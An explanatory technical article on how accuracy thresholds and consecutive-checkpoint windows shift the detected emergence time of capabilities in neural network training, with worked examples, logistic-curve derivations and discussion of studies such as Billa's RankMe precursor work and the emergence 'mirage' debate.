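# Robustness of emergence findings to detection thresholds and window lengths

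## How is the emergence of a capability detected during training?

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At each training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models, a family of language models it released for study, for 143,000 steps.

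During training, the program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers can later test each checkpoint on problems and measure its test accuracy, the share it answers correctly. When an answer has several tokens (the digits, characters or word pieces that a language model writes one at a time), researchers commonly use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every token is right. A model that answers 4,821 when the correct sum is 4,831 scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense.

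Accuracy on a single task often stays near zero for a long stretch of training and then rises quickly. Researchers then say that the capability has emerged. To decide when it emerged, they must choose how high accuracy has to rise and how long it has to stay there.

### Emergence across model sizes and within a training run

The word "emergence" became popular in this field with a different meaning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Each point on their graphs is a separate, finished model. On one arithmetic benchmark, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then the score jumped at the 13-billion-parameter version. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language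 Models*, found that this is the most common definition in the academic literature, although researchers have not settled on one. Researchers also disagree about whether such jumps reflect a change in the models or an all-or-nothing way of scoring them.

To study emergence within a training run, researchers track a single model over training time and identify the step at which it became able to do the task. The detection threshold and window length determine which step they identify.

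The emergence of an ability during training is connected to its emergence with model size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They used ten runs per size, which differed in their random starting values (the "seed"). Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned the task, while all ten runs at both 160 and 410 million parameters did. The training step at which they learned it varied by seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average. A small finished model may therefore lack an ability because training ended too soon. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on an addition task, the final scores of runs that differ only in their seed tend to cluster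 into a high group and a low group. As a result, a researcher who varies the model size while keeping the seed fixed may see a sudden jump with one seed and a smooth rise with another.

### From an accuracy curve to a date

The simplest rule is to pick a threshold, θ, and take the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches it. But accuracy fluctuates, because a test has a finite number of questions and training itself can be unstable. Xu (2026) encountered this problem in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. At high learning rates (large adjustments per step), accuracy repeatedly crossed the threshold without settling, so Xu required a test accuracy of at least 0.98 at three consecutive evaluations.

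That requirement adds a window, w, the number of consecutive checkpoints for which accuracy must stay at or above θ. The combined rule is sustained exceedance. To write it down, number the checkpoints 1 to n, and let s(i) be the training step of checkpoint i and a(i) its accuracy. Then the detected emergence time is

T(θ, w) = s(j), where j is the smallest number for which a(j), a(j+1), …, a(j+w−1) are all at least θ.

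If no such j exists, T(θ, w) is undefined and the rule detects no emergence. Here is an invented run with twelve checkpoints:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Three thresholds and three windows make nine rules, which date the same capability as follows:

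| | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.3 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| θ = 0.5 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| θ = 0.7 | 9,000 | 9,000 | none |

With θ = 0.3 and a window of one, the single accuracy of 0.34 at step 3,000 counts as emergence. Accuracy then dips to 0.21, so a window of three moves the detected emergence to step 5,000. At θ = 0.5, the accuracy of 0.47 at step 7,000 delays detection in the same way. The empty cell occurs because the rule needs five consecutive accuracies above 0.7, and the run ends after only four, starting at step 9,000. This is a lost event, a capability that a looser rule detects and a stricter one does not, even though the model finishes at 0.82.

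T is the step at which the qualifying stretch starts. With θ = 0.5 and w = 5, T is 8,000, but nobody watching the run could have determined this before the test at step 12,000.

There is no standard choice of θ and w. Baherwani and colleagues in effect use a window of one, because their "point of emergence" is the first checkpoint whose most likely next token is the right answer to a single prompt. They assume that the model never goes back to a wrong answer, and they checked that this holds in their data. This lets them find the checkpoint by binary search instead of testing all 154. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, requires the probability the model gives to the right tokens, rather than its accuracy, to exceed a fixed threshold in two consecutive evaluations. Howe had earlier set the threshold at half of each run's maximum, but dropped this after a single outlier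 late in one run distorted it.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the emergence of a capability can be dated. The Pythia developers saved one checkpoint at the start, then one at each power of two up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps. If a Pythia model first passes a test at step 5,000, the change happened between steps 4,000 and 5,000. For this reason, Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint between the two checkpoints.

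### Precursors, precursor rates and lead times

Researchers want to know when capabilities emerge largely because they hope to give developers advance warning of what a model will be able to do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which may leave no time to prepare if nobody expected it. Tests of the capability itself cannot help much, since they detect nothing until the model has it. Measuring the network's internals might give a warning if some internal change reliably came first.

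Suppose that in the invented run such a change occurs at step 4,000. It is a precursor if it comes before the detected emergence time, and its lead time is the difference:

lead time = T(θ, w) − step of the internal change.

Xu and Howe both define lead time this way. For the same model, the change leads by 4,000 steps with a threshold of θ = 0.5 and a window of w = 3, and by 5,000 steps with θ = 0.7 and w = 1 or 3. With θ = 0.3 and w = 1, the lead time is −1,000 steps, so the change came too late to be a precursor.

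An event is an emergence that a rule detects, and the event count is the number of events the rule finds. The invented run contributes one event under eight of the nine rules and none under the ninth. The precursor rate is the share of events that the internal change preceded. For a single run, it can only be 0% or 100%, or undefined if there is no event, but it becomes informative across many runs. If a rule detects 90 events in 100 runs and the internal change came first in 72 of them, the precursor rate is 72/90, or 80%. The ten runs without an event are excluded from the calculation.

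A high rate does not measure how much warning there was. Howe trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that differed only in their seed, and identified the step at which each learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They learned it between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, a component that attends to the previous token formed first, with a median lead of 975 steps. Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, the error that training reduces. It ranked the 30 runs from early to late as well as the component's formation did, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it in effect detected induction as it happened. A signal is also of little use if it appears in runs where the capability never arrives, so Howe built runs in which induction could not form and counted the false alarms there.

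### Billa's study of small transformers

Jayadev Billa's 2026 study applied sustained exceedance on a larger scale. It is useful for examining such rules because Billa changed the rule between successive public versions and published a table showing how the precursor rate varies with θ and w.

Billa trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks: copying a sequence, reversing it, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, L1 to L3. The early versions covered five model sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, for 120 combinations of task, level and size. Billa later added a sixth size, with 151 million parameters, which raised the total to 144. Each test had 1,000 examples, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

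The emergence times that Billa lists fall on multiples of 100 steps up to step 10,000 and on multiples of 500 after that, so the tests were more frequent early in training. The internal measurements followed a separate schedule, with 206 checkpoints for the two smallest models, 76 for the next, 126 for the two after that and 117 for the largest. Billa estimates that the timing of an internal change can be off by a few hundred steps on the coarser schedules.

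With five model sizes and a threshold of 0.5 for three checkpoints, 119 of the 120 combinations of task level and model size produced an emergence event, the earliest at step 100 and the latest at step 56,000. The exception was the hardest multiplication level on the smallest model. The 119 events are not independent, because levels of the same task resemble one another, as do neighbouring model sizes, and Billa puts the effective number closer to 40. Billa also sorts the tasks by when they emerge. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication are "hard" and mostly take thousands of steps or more, while the other five are "easy" and mostly emerge within the first 2,500 steps.

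The internal change that Billa follows is in RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions a network's internal representations effectively use. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed it as a way to judge image models without labelled data, and took the formula from work on effective rank that Roy and Vetterli published in 2007. Run N inputs through the network and record, for each, the list of K numbers that the network computes internally. Stack the lists into a table with N rows and K columns. The singular values of that table, σ(1), σ(2) and so on, measure how much the data spread along each of its independent directions. Divide each by their sum to get shares p(1), p(2), … that add up to one. RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

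RankMe = exp( −Σ p(k) ln p(k) ), where p(k) = σ(k) / Σ σ(i).

If four directions have equal shares of 0.25, RankMe is exactly 4. If one direction has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 1.2, although the table still has four dimensions in the strict sense. An ordinary count of dimensions needs a cut-off below which a singular value counts as zero, and rounding errors can change the result. Garrido and colleagues preferred the entropy version because it needs no such cut-off. (A measure chosen for having no threshold thus ends up in a comparison with a date that depends heavily on one.)

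In Billa's models, RankMe drops sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then partly recovers, in every task and at every model size. The Depth of the collapse depends on the task. For modular arithmetic, RankMe falls to about two dimensions at all sizes, which is consistent with the fact that numbers in modular arithmetic can lie on a circle. The collapse also occurs outside toy problems. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports it in Pythia and in OLMo, another openly released family of language models. In those models it happens while the learning rate is ramping up, when outputs are repetitive and ignore the context. The representations then expand and later contract again. Li and colleagues compute the shares from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which correspond to squared singular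 values, so their RankMe figures are not directly comparable with those from the formula above.

Billa dates the internal change to the step within the first 10,000 at which RankMe is lowest, and counts the change as a precursor if that step comes before the detected emergence time. For the three hard tasks at level L2, the change was a precursor at all six model sizes.

In the first two versions of the study, Billa counted the capability as present once accuracy had stayed at or above 0.1 for five consecutive checkpoints. From the third version on, he required 0.5 for three checkpoints. The net effect of the higher threshold and shorter window depends on the shape of the curve. On the invented run above, the original rule puts emergence at step 3,000 and the later rule puts it at step 8,000, so the internal change at step 4,000 is a precursor only under the later rule.

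## What does the accuracy threshold do to the detected time?

Billa raised the accuracy threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and shortened the window from five checkpoints to three at the same time. The threshold is simpler to analyse, because raising it alone can only delay the detected emergence time or cause the event to be missed.

To see why, take any w consecutive checkpoints with accuracies of at least 0.5. Those accuracies are also at least 0.3. Every stretch that meets the higher threshold therefore meets the lower one too, so the first stretch to meet the lower threshold cannot start later than the first to meet the higher. For two thresholds θ < θ′ and the same window,

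T(θ, w) ≤ T(θ′, w), unless T(θ′, w) is undefined.

This is true of every accuracy curve, however noisy, as long as both thresholds are fixed numbers. Finding later dates at a higher θ is therefore not evidence about the models, but the size of the delay and the number of lost events do depend on them. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) detected all 120 events at θ = 0.3 with a window of three. Raising θ to 0.7 delayed detection but removed only one event, the hardest multiplication level on the smallest model, which was already lost at 0.4.

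### How far the date moves

A logistic curve is a convenient model of accuracy that rises from zero to one:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t0)/s)).

Here t0 is the step at which accuracy passes 0.5, and s, also in steps, sets how gradual the rise is. Setting a(t) equal to θ gives θ/(1 − θ) = exp((t − t0)/s), and taking logarithms gives the detected time, if we ignore noise and the gaps between checkpoints:

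T(θ) = t0 + s ln(θ/(1 − θ)).

Raising θ from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the logarithm from −0.85 to +0.85, which delays T by about 1.7s. If s is 50 steps, the delay is 85 steps, which is less than the 100 steps between Billa's early tests. If s is 2,000 steps, the delay is 3,400 steps.

The spread of T over a range of thresholds therefore measures how abrupt the learning was. In the invented run from the previous section, a window of three puts emergence at step 5,000 for θ = 0.3 and at step 9,000 for θ = 0.7. Dividing the difference by 1.7 gives an s of about 2,400 steps. That capability emerged too gradually to have a sharp date at any θ. This is a finding about the model, and a researcher should report it with the dates.

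The estimate works only if both thresholds lie well below the level at which accuracy stops rising. If accuracy levels off at c instead of 1, the formula becomes T(θ) = t0 + s ln(θ/(c − θ)). The delay grows without limit as θ approaches c, and the event is not detected if θ is above c. With c = 0.82, the final accuracy in the invented run, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 delays detection by 2.3 times s, and the estimate of s drops to about 1,700 steps.

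Accuracy is also an average over many questions, so it can rise slowly even if each question flips from wrong to right in an instant, as long as they flip at different times. Baherwani and colleagues worked with single prompts because emergence times varied slightly once they included several. They also trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in separate jumps, and each jump came from learning the rule for one output bit. With thousands of such jumps instead of 16, the total would probably look smooth. A large s can mean that the model learned each item slowly, or that it learned the items one after another.

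### Exact match and long answers

Exact-match scoring makes a threshold stricter than it appears. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^k. A threshold of θ on exact-match accuracy is then equivalent to a threshold of θ^(1/k) on per-token accuracy. The table shows this for a four-token answer, assuming that per-token accuracy follows the logistic curve and passes 0.5 at t0.

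| θ | Detected time, one-token answer | Per-token accuracy needed, four-token answer | Detected time, four-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | t0 − 2.20s | 0.56 | t0 + 0.25s |
| 0.3 | t0 − 0.85s | 0.74 | t0 + 1.05s |
| 0.5 | t0 | 0.84 | t0 + 1.66s |
| 0.7 | t0 + 0.85s | 0.91 | t0 + 2.37s |

Under exact match, even a threshold of 0.1 on the four-token task requires the model to get more than half of the tokens right. At θ = 0.5, the four-token task emerges 1.66s later than the one-token task, although the model learned the tokens of both at the same pace. The gap between the detected times at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 is also shorter for the four-token task, at 1.3s rather than 1.7s, so exact match makes the same learning look more abrupt as well as later. These gaps are comparable between tasks only if the answers are of similar length.

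The formula p^k assumes that the model's errors on different tokens are independent, but they often aren't. In Billa's parity task, the model spells out ODD or EVEN one character at a time. The first letter determines the rest, so effectively only one token is uncertain. k also matters little for copying. On the smallest model, copying three tokens emerged at step 700, and copying five or eight tokens at step 800. In the formula for T, the extra delay from a longer answer is a multiple of s, and this delay is small if the model learns to copy within a hundred steps or so.

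### Thresholds at guessing level

On some tasks a model can reach θ = 0.5 without learning anything about the problem. Parity has two possible answers, so a model that has only learned to write one of the two words scores about 0.5. Comparison has three (LESS, EQUAL and GREATER), but EQUAL is rare for larger numbers. If Billa drew both numbers evenly and independently, one in 90 two-digit pairs is equal, and a model that always answers LESS scores 49.4%. It scores 49.9% on three-digit numbers and 45% on one-digit numbers.

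When accuracy starts from a guessing level g instead of zero, the logistic formula becomes T(θ) = t0 + s ln((θ − g)/(1 − θ)). As θ falls to g, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the learning curve has no point where accuracy equals g. If the threshold is set there, noise in the test results determines the detected time.

These are the dates in the version of Billa's study with five model sizes, for θ = 0.5 and a window of three:

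| | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 4 bits | 4,000 | 300 | 200 | 600 | 900 |
| Parity, 6 bits | 2,500 | 900 | 3,900 | 100 | 800 |
| Parity, 8 bits | 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 900 | 300 |
| Comparison, 1 digit | 1,400 | 900 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Comparison, 2 digits | 300 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Comparison, 3 digits | 300 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The parity dates don't follow difficulty or model size. Billa suggests that the irregularities come from interactions between task structure and model capacity. Guessing is a simpler explanation, though this is an inference from the published tables. A model that guesses at parity will score 0.5 or more on about half of its tests, so three such tests in a row are about as likely as three heads in a row. Getting three heads in a row takes 14 coin tosses on average, which puts the average start of the run at the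 twelfth toss. With a test every 100 steps, the mean start is step 1,200 and the median is step 800. The 15 parity dates in the table have a mean of 1,167 and a median of 900.

That agreement could be a coincidence. The coin-tossing model also assumes that successive scores are independent, which would be false if every checkpoint were tested on the same 1,000 questions. But the emergence dates for comparison also fit the guessing explanation. One-digit comparison should be the easiest level, yet it emerges later than the two harder levels at all five model sizes. A guesser's expected score at one digit is five percentage points below the threshold, about three standard errors on a test of 1,000 questions, so it will rarely pass by chance. It will pass more often with two or three digits, where the gap is less than one point.

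A later version of the study, with six model sizes, lists different detected times under the same rule, presumably because Billa retrained the models. For six-bit parity on the model with 25.2 million parameters, the detected time moved from step 100 to step 2,500. At that difficulty level, the detected times for tasks other than parity and comparison changed by less than a factor of two.

The models did learn parity, since the 119 events that remain at θ = 0.7 include all the parity events, and guessing cannot keep accuracy that high. But they probably learned it later than the table indicates.

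### The dispute over metrics

The p^k argument is central to a wider dispute about whether emergence is real. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the reported jumps between smaller and larger models come from how researchers score the models. If the probability of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, exact match can turn that improvement into a jump. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, the curves became smooth. They also added test questions and found that small models which had seemed to score zero were slightly above chance. Schaeffer put the claim strongly to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

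The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. Suppose each model has a continuous score Z on a task, and a benchmark reports only how often Z exceeds a cut-off τ. Even if the distribution of Z shifts steadily, the reported share can rise sharply as most of the distribution crosses τ. A date of emergence then depends on two cut-offs, because the benchmark applies τ to each answer and the researcher applies θ to the resulting accuracy. The textbook recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, and analysing questions of different difficulty separately.

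Berti and colleagues doubt that the alternative metric, edit distance, measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000 but has only one token wrong, so it scores as nearly right on edit distance. They also object that some of the smooth-looking curves are plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

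The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the results against the training loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy for all three model sizes stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to climb. If all-or-nothing scoring had caused the flat stretch, a continuous metric should have risen earlier, but the probability that the models gave to the correct option did not.

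Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, where lower is better. Before the loss reached 2.2, the score improved but got no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had been confident in wrong answers and were learning to spread probability more evenly across the options. A continuous metric can thus improve for a long time while the model learns nothing about which answer is correct.

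Du and colleagues, however, describe performance as climbing gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping. Because learning starts sharply but performance then rises slowly, a threshold just above 25% would give a well-defined date, while a threshold of 50% would give a much less precise one.

Later work has mostly supported a position between the two. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, even when they measured it by validation loss, which is continuous. Berti and colleagues also report that the clusters of successful and failed runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* persist under a continuous per-token loss. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.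 But they compared finished models with one another, which reveals little about how quickly any single model learned.

Evidence from single training runs is more relevant to dating emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about accuracy thresholds and still finds discontinuities with continuous internal measures. In the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the correct next token stays very small, then jumps from one checkpoint to the next. The jump may still have taken up to 1,000 steps, the usual gap between Pythia checkpoints.

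Some papers, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still make the simple version of the metric argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples. The evidence above seems to support this. The review leaves open which transitions in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms. Berti and colleagues, following Krakauer and colleagues (2025), go further and hold that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle that question without evidence about the model's internals. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the related philosophical point that plotting an ability on a smoother scale does not change the fact that the model acquired it.

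### Log-probability and accuracy in the same run

Billa recorded both accuracy and a continuous metric, log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It is zero when the model is certain of that token and becomes more negative as the model becomes less certain. Log-probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. On the hardest multiplication level, the smallest model passed the log-probability midpoint at step 1,500 but never reached 50% accuracy.

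In an earlier version of the paper, Billa took this gap as confirmation of the mirage, with accuracy missing learning that is already under way. In the current version, Billa dates emergence by accuracy, because accuracy is typically between 0 and 15% when log-probability passes its midpoint, so the model cannot yet do the task. Using the earlier log-probability date would also leave less time for any precursor to come first.

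The later reading is better, because a rough calculation suggests that the midpoint mostly marks when the model learns what an answer looks like. Billa's models choose among 41 characters. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly gives each character 1/41, for a log-probability of −3.71, and a perfect model scores 0. If the midpoint lies halfway between these scores, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.16. A model that has learned only that the answer to a multiplication consists of digits already gives each digit 0.10. On parity, a model that writes ODD or EVEN at random is well past the midpoint, because only the first letter is uncertain.

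In the earlier version, Billa attributes the differences between tasks to the length of their answers. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets a whole four-digit product right only 41% of the time, and multiplication has the largest average gap, a factor of 15. But length can't be the whole explanation, because copying and reversing involve up to eight tokens and have gaps of only 3 to 4, while parity, with one uncertain letter, falls in a group with gaps of 5 to 9. The slope s must also matter. Multiplication is slow to learn, so each additional digit adds many steps.

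### Four kinds of threshold

So far θ has been an absolute threshold, the same number for every task. Researchers can also set it relative to the guessing level or to the run's own results. The table applies four versions of "halfway" to the invented run, which is assumed to have a guessing level of zero, and to a parity run whose accuracy starts at 0 and peaks at 0.98.

| Kind of threshold | Halfway between | Accuracy required, parity run | Accuracy required, invented run | Invented run's date (w = 3) |
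|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8,000 |
| Chance-adjusted | guessing level and 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 8,000 |
| Midpoint | the run's lowest and highest accuracy | 0.49 | 0.42 | 6,000 |
| Fraction of maximum | 0 and the run's highest accuracy | 0.49 | 0.41 | 5,000 |

Only the chance-adjusted threshold handles parity properly. It equals g + f(1 − g), where g is the accuracy of guessing and f is the share of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy that the model must close. For a four-option test and f = 0.5, the threshold is 0.625. Du and colleagues measure performance on this kind of scale, with random guessing at zero, when they define emergence. The researcher has to work out g for each task, and for the comparison task it also depends on the number of digits.

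Midpoint and fraction-of-maximum thresholds adapt to tasks on which the model never gets close to full accuracy. The midpoint also works for log-probability, which has no natural pass mark. A fraction of the maximum does not, because log-probability is negative, and half of a negative maximum is above the maximum, so the run could never reach it. The drawback of both thresholds is that the detected date depends on later training. Suppose the invented run continues past step 12,000 and accuracy peaks at 0.98. Half of the maximum is then 0.49 instead of 0.41, and the date moves from step 5,000 to step 8,000, although the first 12,000 steps are unchanged. A fraction-of-maximum rule can also detect emergence in a run that fails to learn the task. If accuracy peaks at 4%, a threshold of half the maximum is met at 2%.

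The rule that Howe abandoned, 50% of each run's maximum, failed twice, first in experiments on grokking. Howe nonetheless fixed the same rule in advance for a study of public Pythia checkpoints, where a late outlier distorted the maximum for one of the models. Howe's metric is how much better a model predicts random sequences when they repeat, measured in nats. It has no upper limit, so a single outlier can push half the maximum far above the run's usual level. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, which limits how much an outlier can distort the threshold.

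Howe instead adopted an absolute threshold of 2 nats, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by about 7.4. The exact threshold made little difference for the Pythia models. The advantage rose from 0.022 nats at one tested checkpoint to 9.7 at the next, so any threshold between those values would have given the same checkpoint.

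## What does the length of the window do to the detected time?

A longer window screens out most of the tests that a model passes by luck, but it can delay the detected date of a real emergence or miss the emergence entirely. How well it works depends on why accuracy fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next.

### Why accuracy fluctuates

One reason is that a test has a limited number of questions. If a model can answer a share p of all possible questions, its score on n questions drawn at random has a standard error of

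√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.5, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.6 percentage points for the small transformers, which were given 1,000 questions in each test. Billa's prompt sets for the Pythia models had between 16 and 200 items. The standard error is 3.5 points for the 200 arithmetic items and 9.8 points for the 26 simple deductions.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model's true accuracy is 0.45. The model will pass a 1,000-question test less than 0.1% of the time, a 200-question test 9% of the time, and a 26-question test 37% of the time. If the researcher draws new questions for each checkpoint, it will pass three 26-question tests in a row only 5% of the time.

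If every checkpoint gets the same 26 questions, the errors are no longer independent. When those questions happen to be easy, the scores are too high throughout training, and no window corrects that, because a window filters out only error that changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. If the model also barely changes between checkpoints, it gives nearly the same answers each time, and ten passes are hardly more informative than one. A fixed test set does make neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare.

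Training also makes scores fluctuate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models, varying the random starting values and the order of the data, and tested every intermediate checkpoint. The variation among the last checkpoints of a single run correlated strongly with the variation between starting values (R² of 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and between checkpoints over the whole run (0.95). One finished run is therefore enough to identify the noisy benchmarks, but it may not show how large the noise is around emergence, when the model is changing quickly.

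*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the OLMo family, applied the same method to the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model. It then replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible. It also dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ, because models usually oscillated between predicting the more common answer and the rarer one. Adding questions would not stop these swings, because if 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" still falls from 60% to 40% accuracy.

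*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) illustrates how misleading one checkpoint can be. It examines whether language models benefit from first training on an artificial bracket language. At step 10,000, this extra training appeared to raise one 500-million-parameter model's score on BLiMP, a grammar test, by 2.93 points. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the effect was −0.28 points, and only two of the six favoured the extra training. Averages over a set of other tasks were much steadier. The single-checkpoint and six-checkpoint estimates for these differed by about half a point on average and had the same sign in all 12 comparisons.

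Researchers can measure such noise before they choose a window by calculating how far scores stray from their trend. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, divided each benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation across checkpoints, and dropped benchmarks that were noisy or did not track training progress. That ratio is a poor guide for dating emergence because learning also raises the standard deviation, even when accuracy climbs cleanly from zero to one.

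### When a longer window moves the date

Lengthening the window, like raising the threshold, can never make the detected time earlier, because any w + 1 consecutive passes begin with w consecutive passes. On a steadily rising curve, it does not make the detected time later either, provided the run is long enough to complete the window, because accuracy stays above θ once it has crossed. The detected time becomes later only if accuracy drops back below θ before the longer window is complete.

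Listing the stretches of consecutive passes shows the effect of every window length at once. At θ = 0.5, the invented run has a stretch of one checkpoint at step 6,000 and a stretch of five from step 8,000 to the end. T is therefore 6,000 for w = 1, 8,000 for windows of two to five, and undefined for longer ones. At θ = 0.7, the run has a single stretch of four checkpoints. The dip from 0.74 to 0.71 within it has no effect because 0.71 is still a pass.

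With θ at 0.5, the rule detected 119 of 120 events whether Billa used a window of three, five or ten checkpoints. But some detected times must have changed, because the precursor rates rose as the window lengthened.

Slow learning makes dips below the threshold more likely. Billa lists the accuracy at the last checkpoint before each detected emergence, for level L2 and five model sizes. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, it was between 0.41 and 0.50 in 14 of 15 cases, so a change of a few points could move a model from above the threshold to below it. On copying and reversing, it was 0.02 or lower in six of ten cases, then rose to at least 0.50 by the next checkpoint.

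A researcher could instead require the mean accuracy over w checkpoints to reach θ, so that one checkpoint below θ doesn't restart the count. With θ = 0.5 and w = 3, this dates emergence in the invented run to step 6,000 instead of 8,000, because the accuracies of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.63 average 0.55. But when learning is abrupt, the mean can date emergence too early. Accuracies of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.95 average 0.58, which would place emergence at a checkpoint where the model scored 5%.

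### Dating by the first or the last checkpoint

A researcher could use the step of the last checkpoint in the window instead of T. With θ = 0.5, the invented run's date would then be 10,000 for w = 3 and 12,000 for w = 5, although T is 8,000 for both.

If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, dating emergence by the last checkpoint in the window adds w − 1 intervals to the detected time on every curve, even a perfectly smooth one. This delay comes from the rule, not the model. An internal change that coincides with the crossing would therefore appear to precede emergence by w − 1 intervals.

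The first checkpoint is the better choice for a study of a finished run. A paper should state which convention it uses, since "50% for three consecutive checkpoints" fits both.

### How long a model takes to pass w tests in a row

Suppose accuracy hovers near the threshold and the model passes each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. Let E(w) be the expected number of tests up to and including the last of w consecutive passes. The model first needs w − 1 passes in a row, which takes E(w − 1) tests on average, and then one more. If it fails that one, which has probability 1 − p, it has to start again:

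E(w) = E(w − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(w), so E(w) = (E(w − 1) + 1)/p.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(w) = (p^−w − 1)/(1 − p).

| Chance of passing each test | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 62 | 2,046 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 | 114.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 18.7 |
| 0.99 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 10.6 |

Emergence is detected at the test where the window starts, which is w − 1 tests before the window ends. For p = 0.9, this is on average test 1.7 with a window of three and test 9.7 with a window of ten.

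On a large test, p passes quickly through intermediate values. With 1,000 questions and θ = 0.5, p reaches 0.9 when the true accuracy is about 52%. On the logistic curve from the previous section, accuracy takes 0.16s steps to climb from 48% to 52%. That is 8 steps if s is 50, and about 380 steps if s is 2,400, the estimate for the invented run. With 26 questions, p doesn't reach 0.9 until the true accuracy is about 60%, so it stays at intermediate values for much longer.

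If each test has 1,000 questions and a longer window moves the detected time by thousands of steps, the cause is probably either a real drop in performance or the model guessing on a task where chance accuracy is close to θ, rather than the limited number of questions.

A window of ten filters out most such guessing. The smallest model in Billa's study had 206 checkpoints. A coin tossed 206 times is almost certain to produce three heads in a row, but has only about a 9% chance of producing ten.

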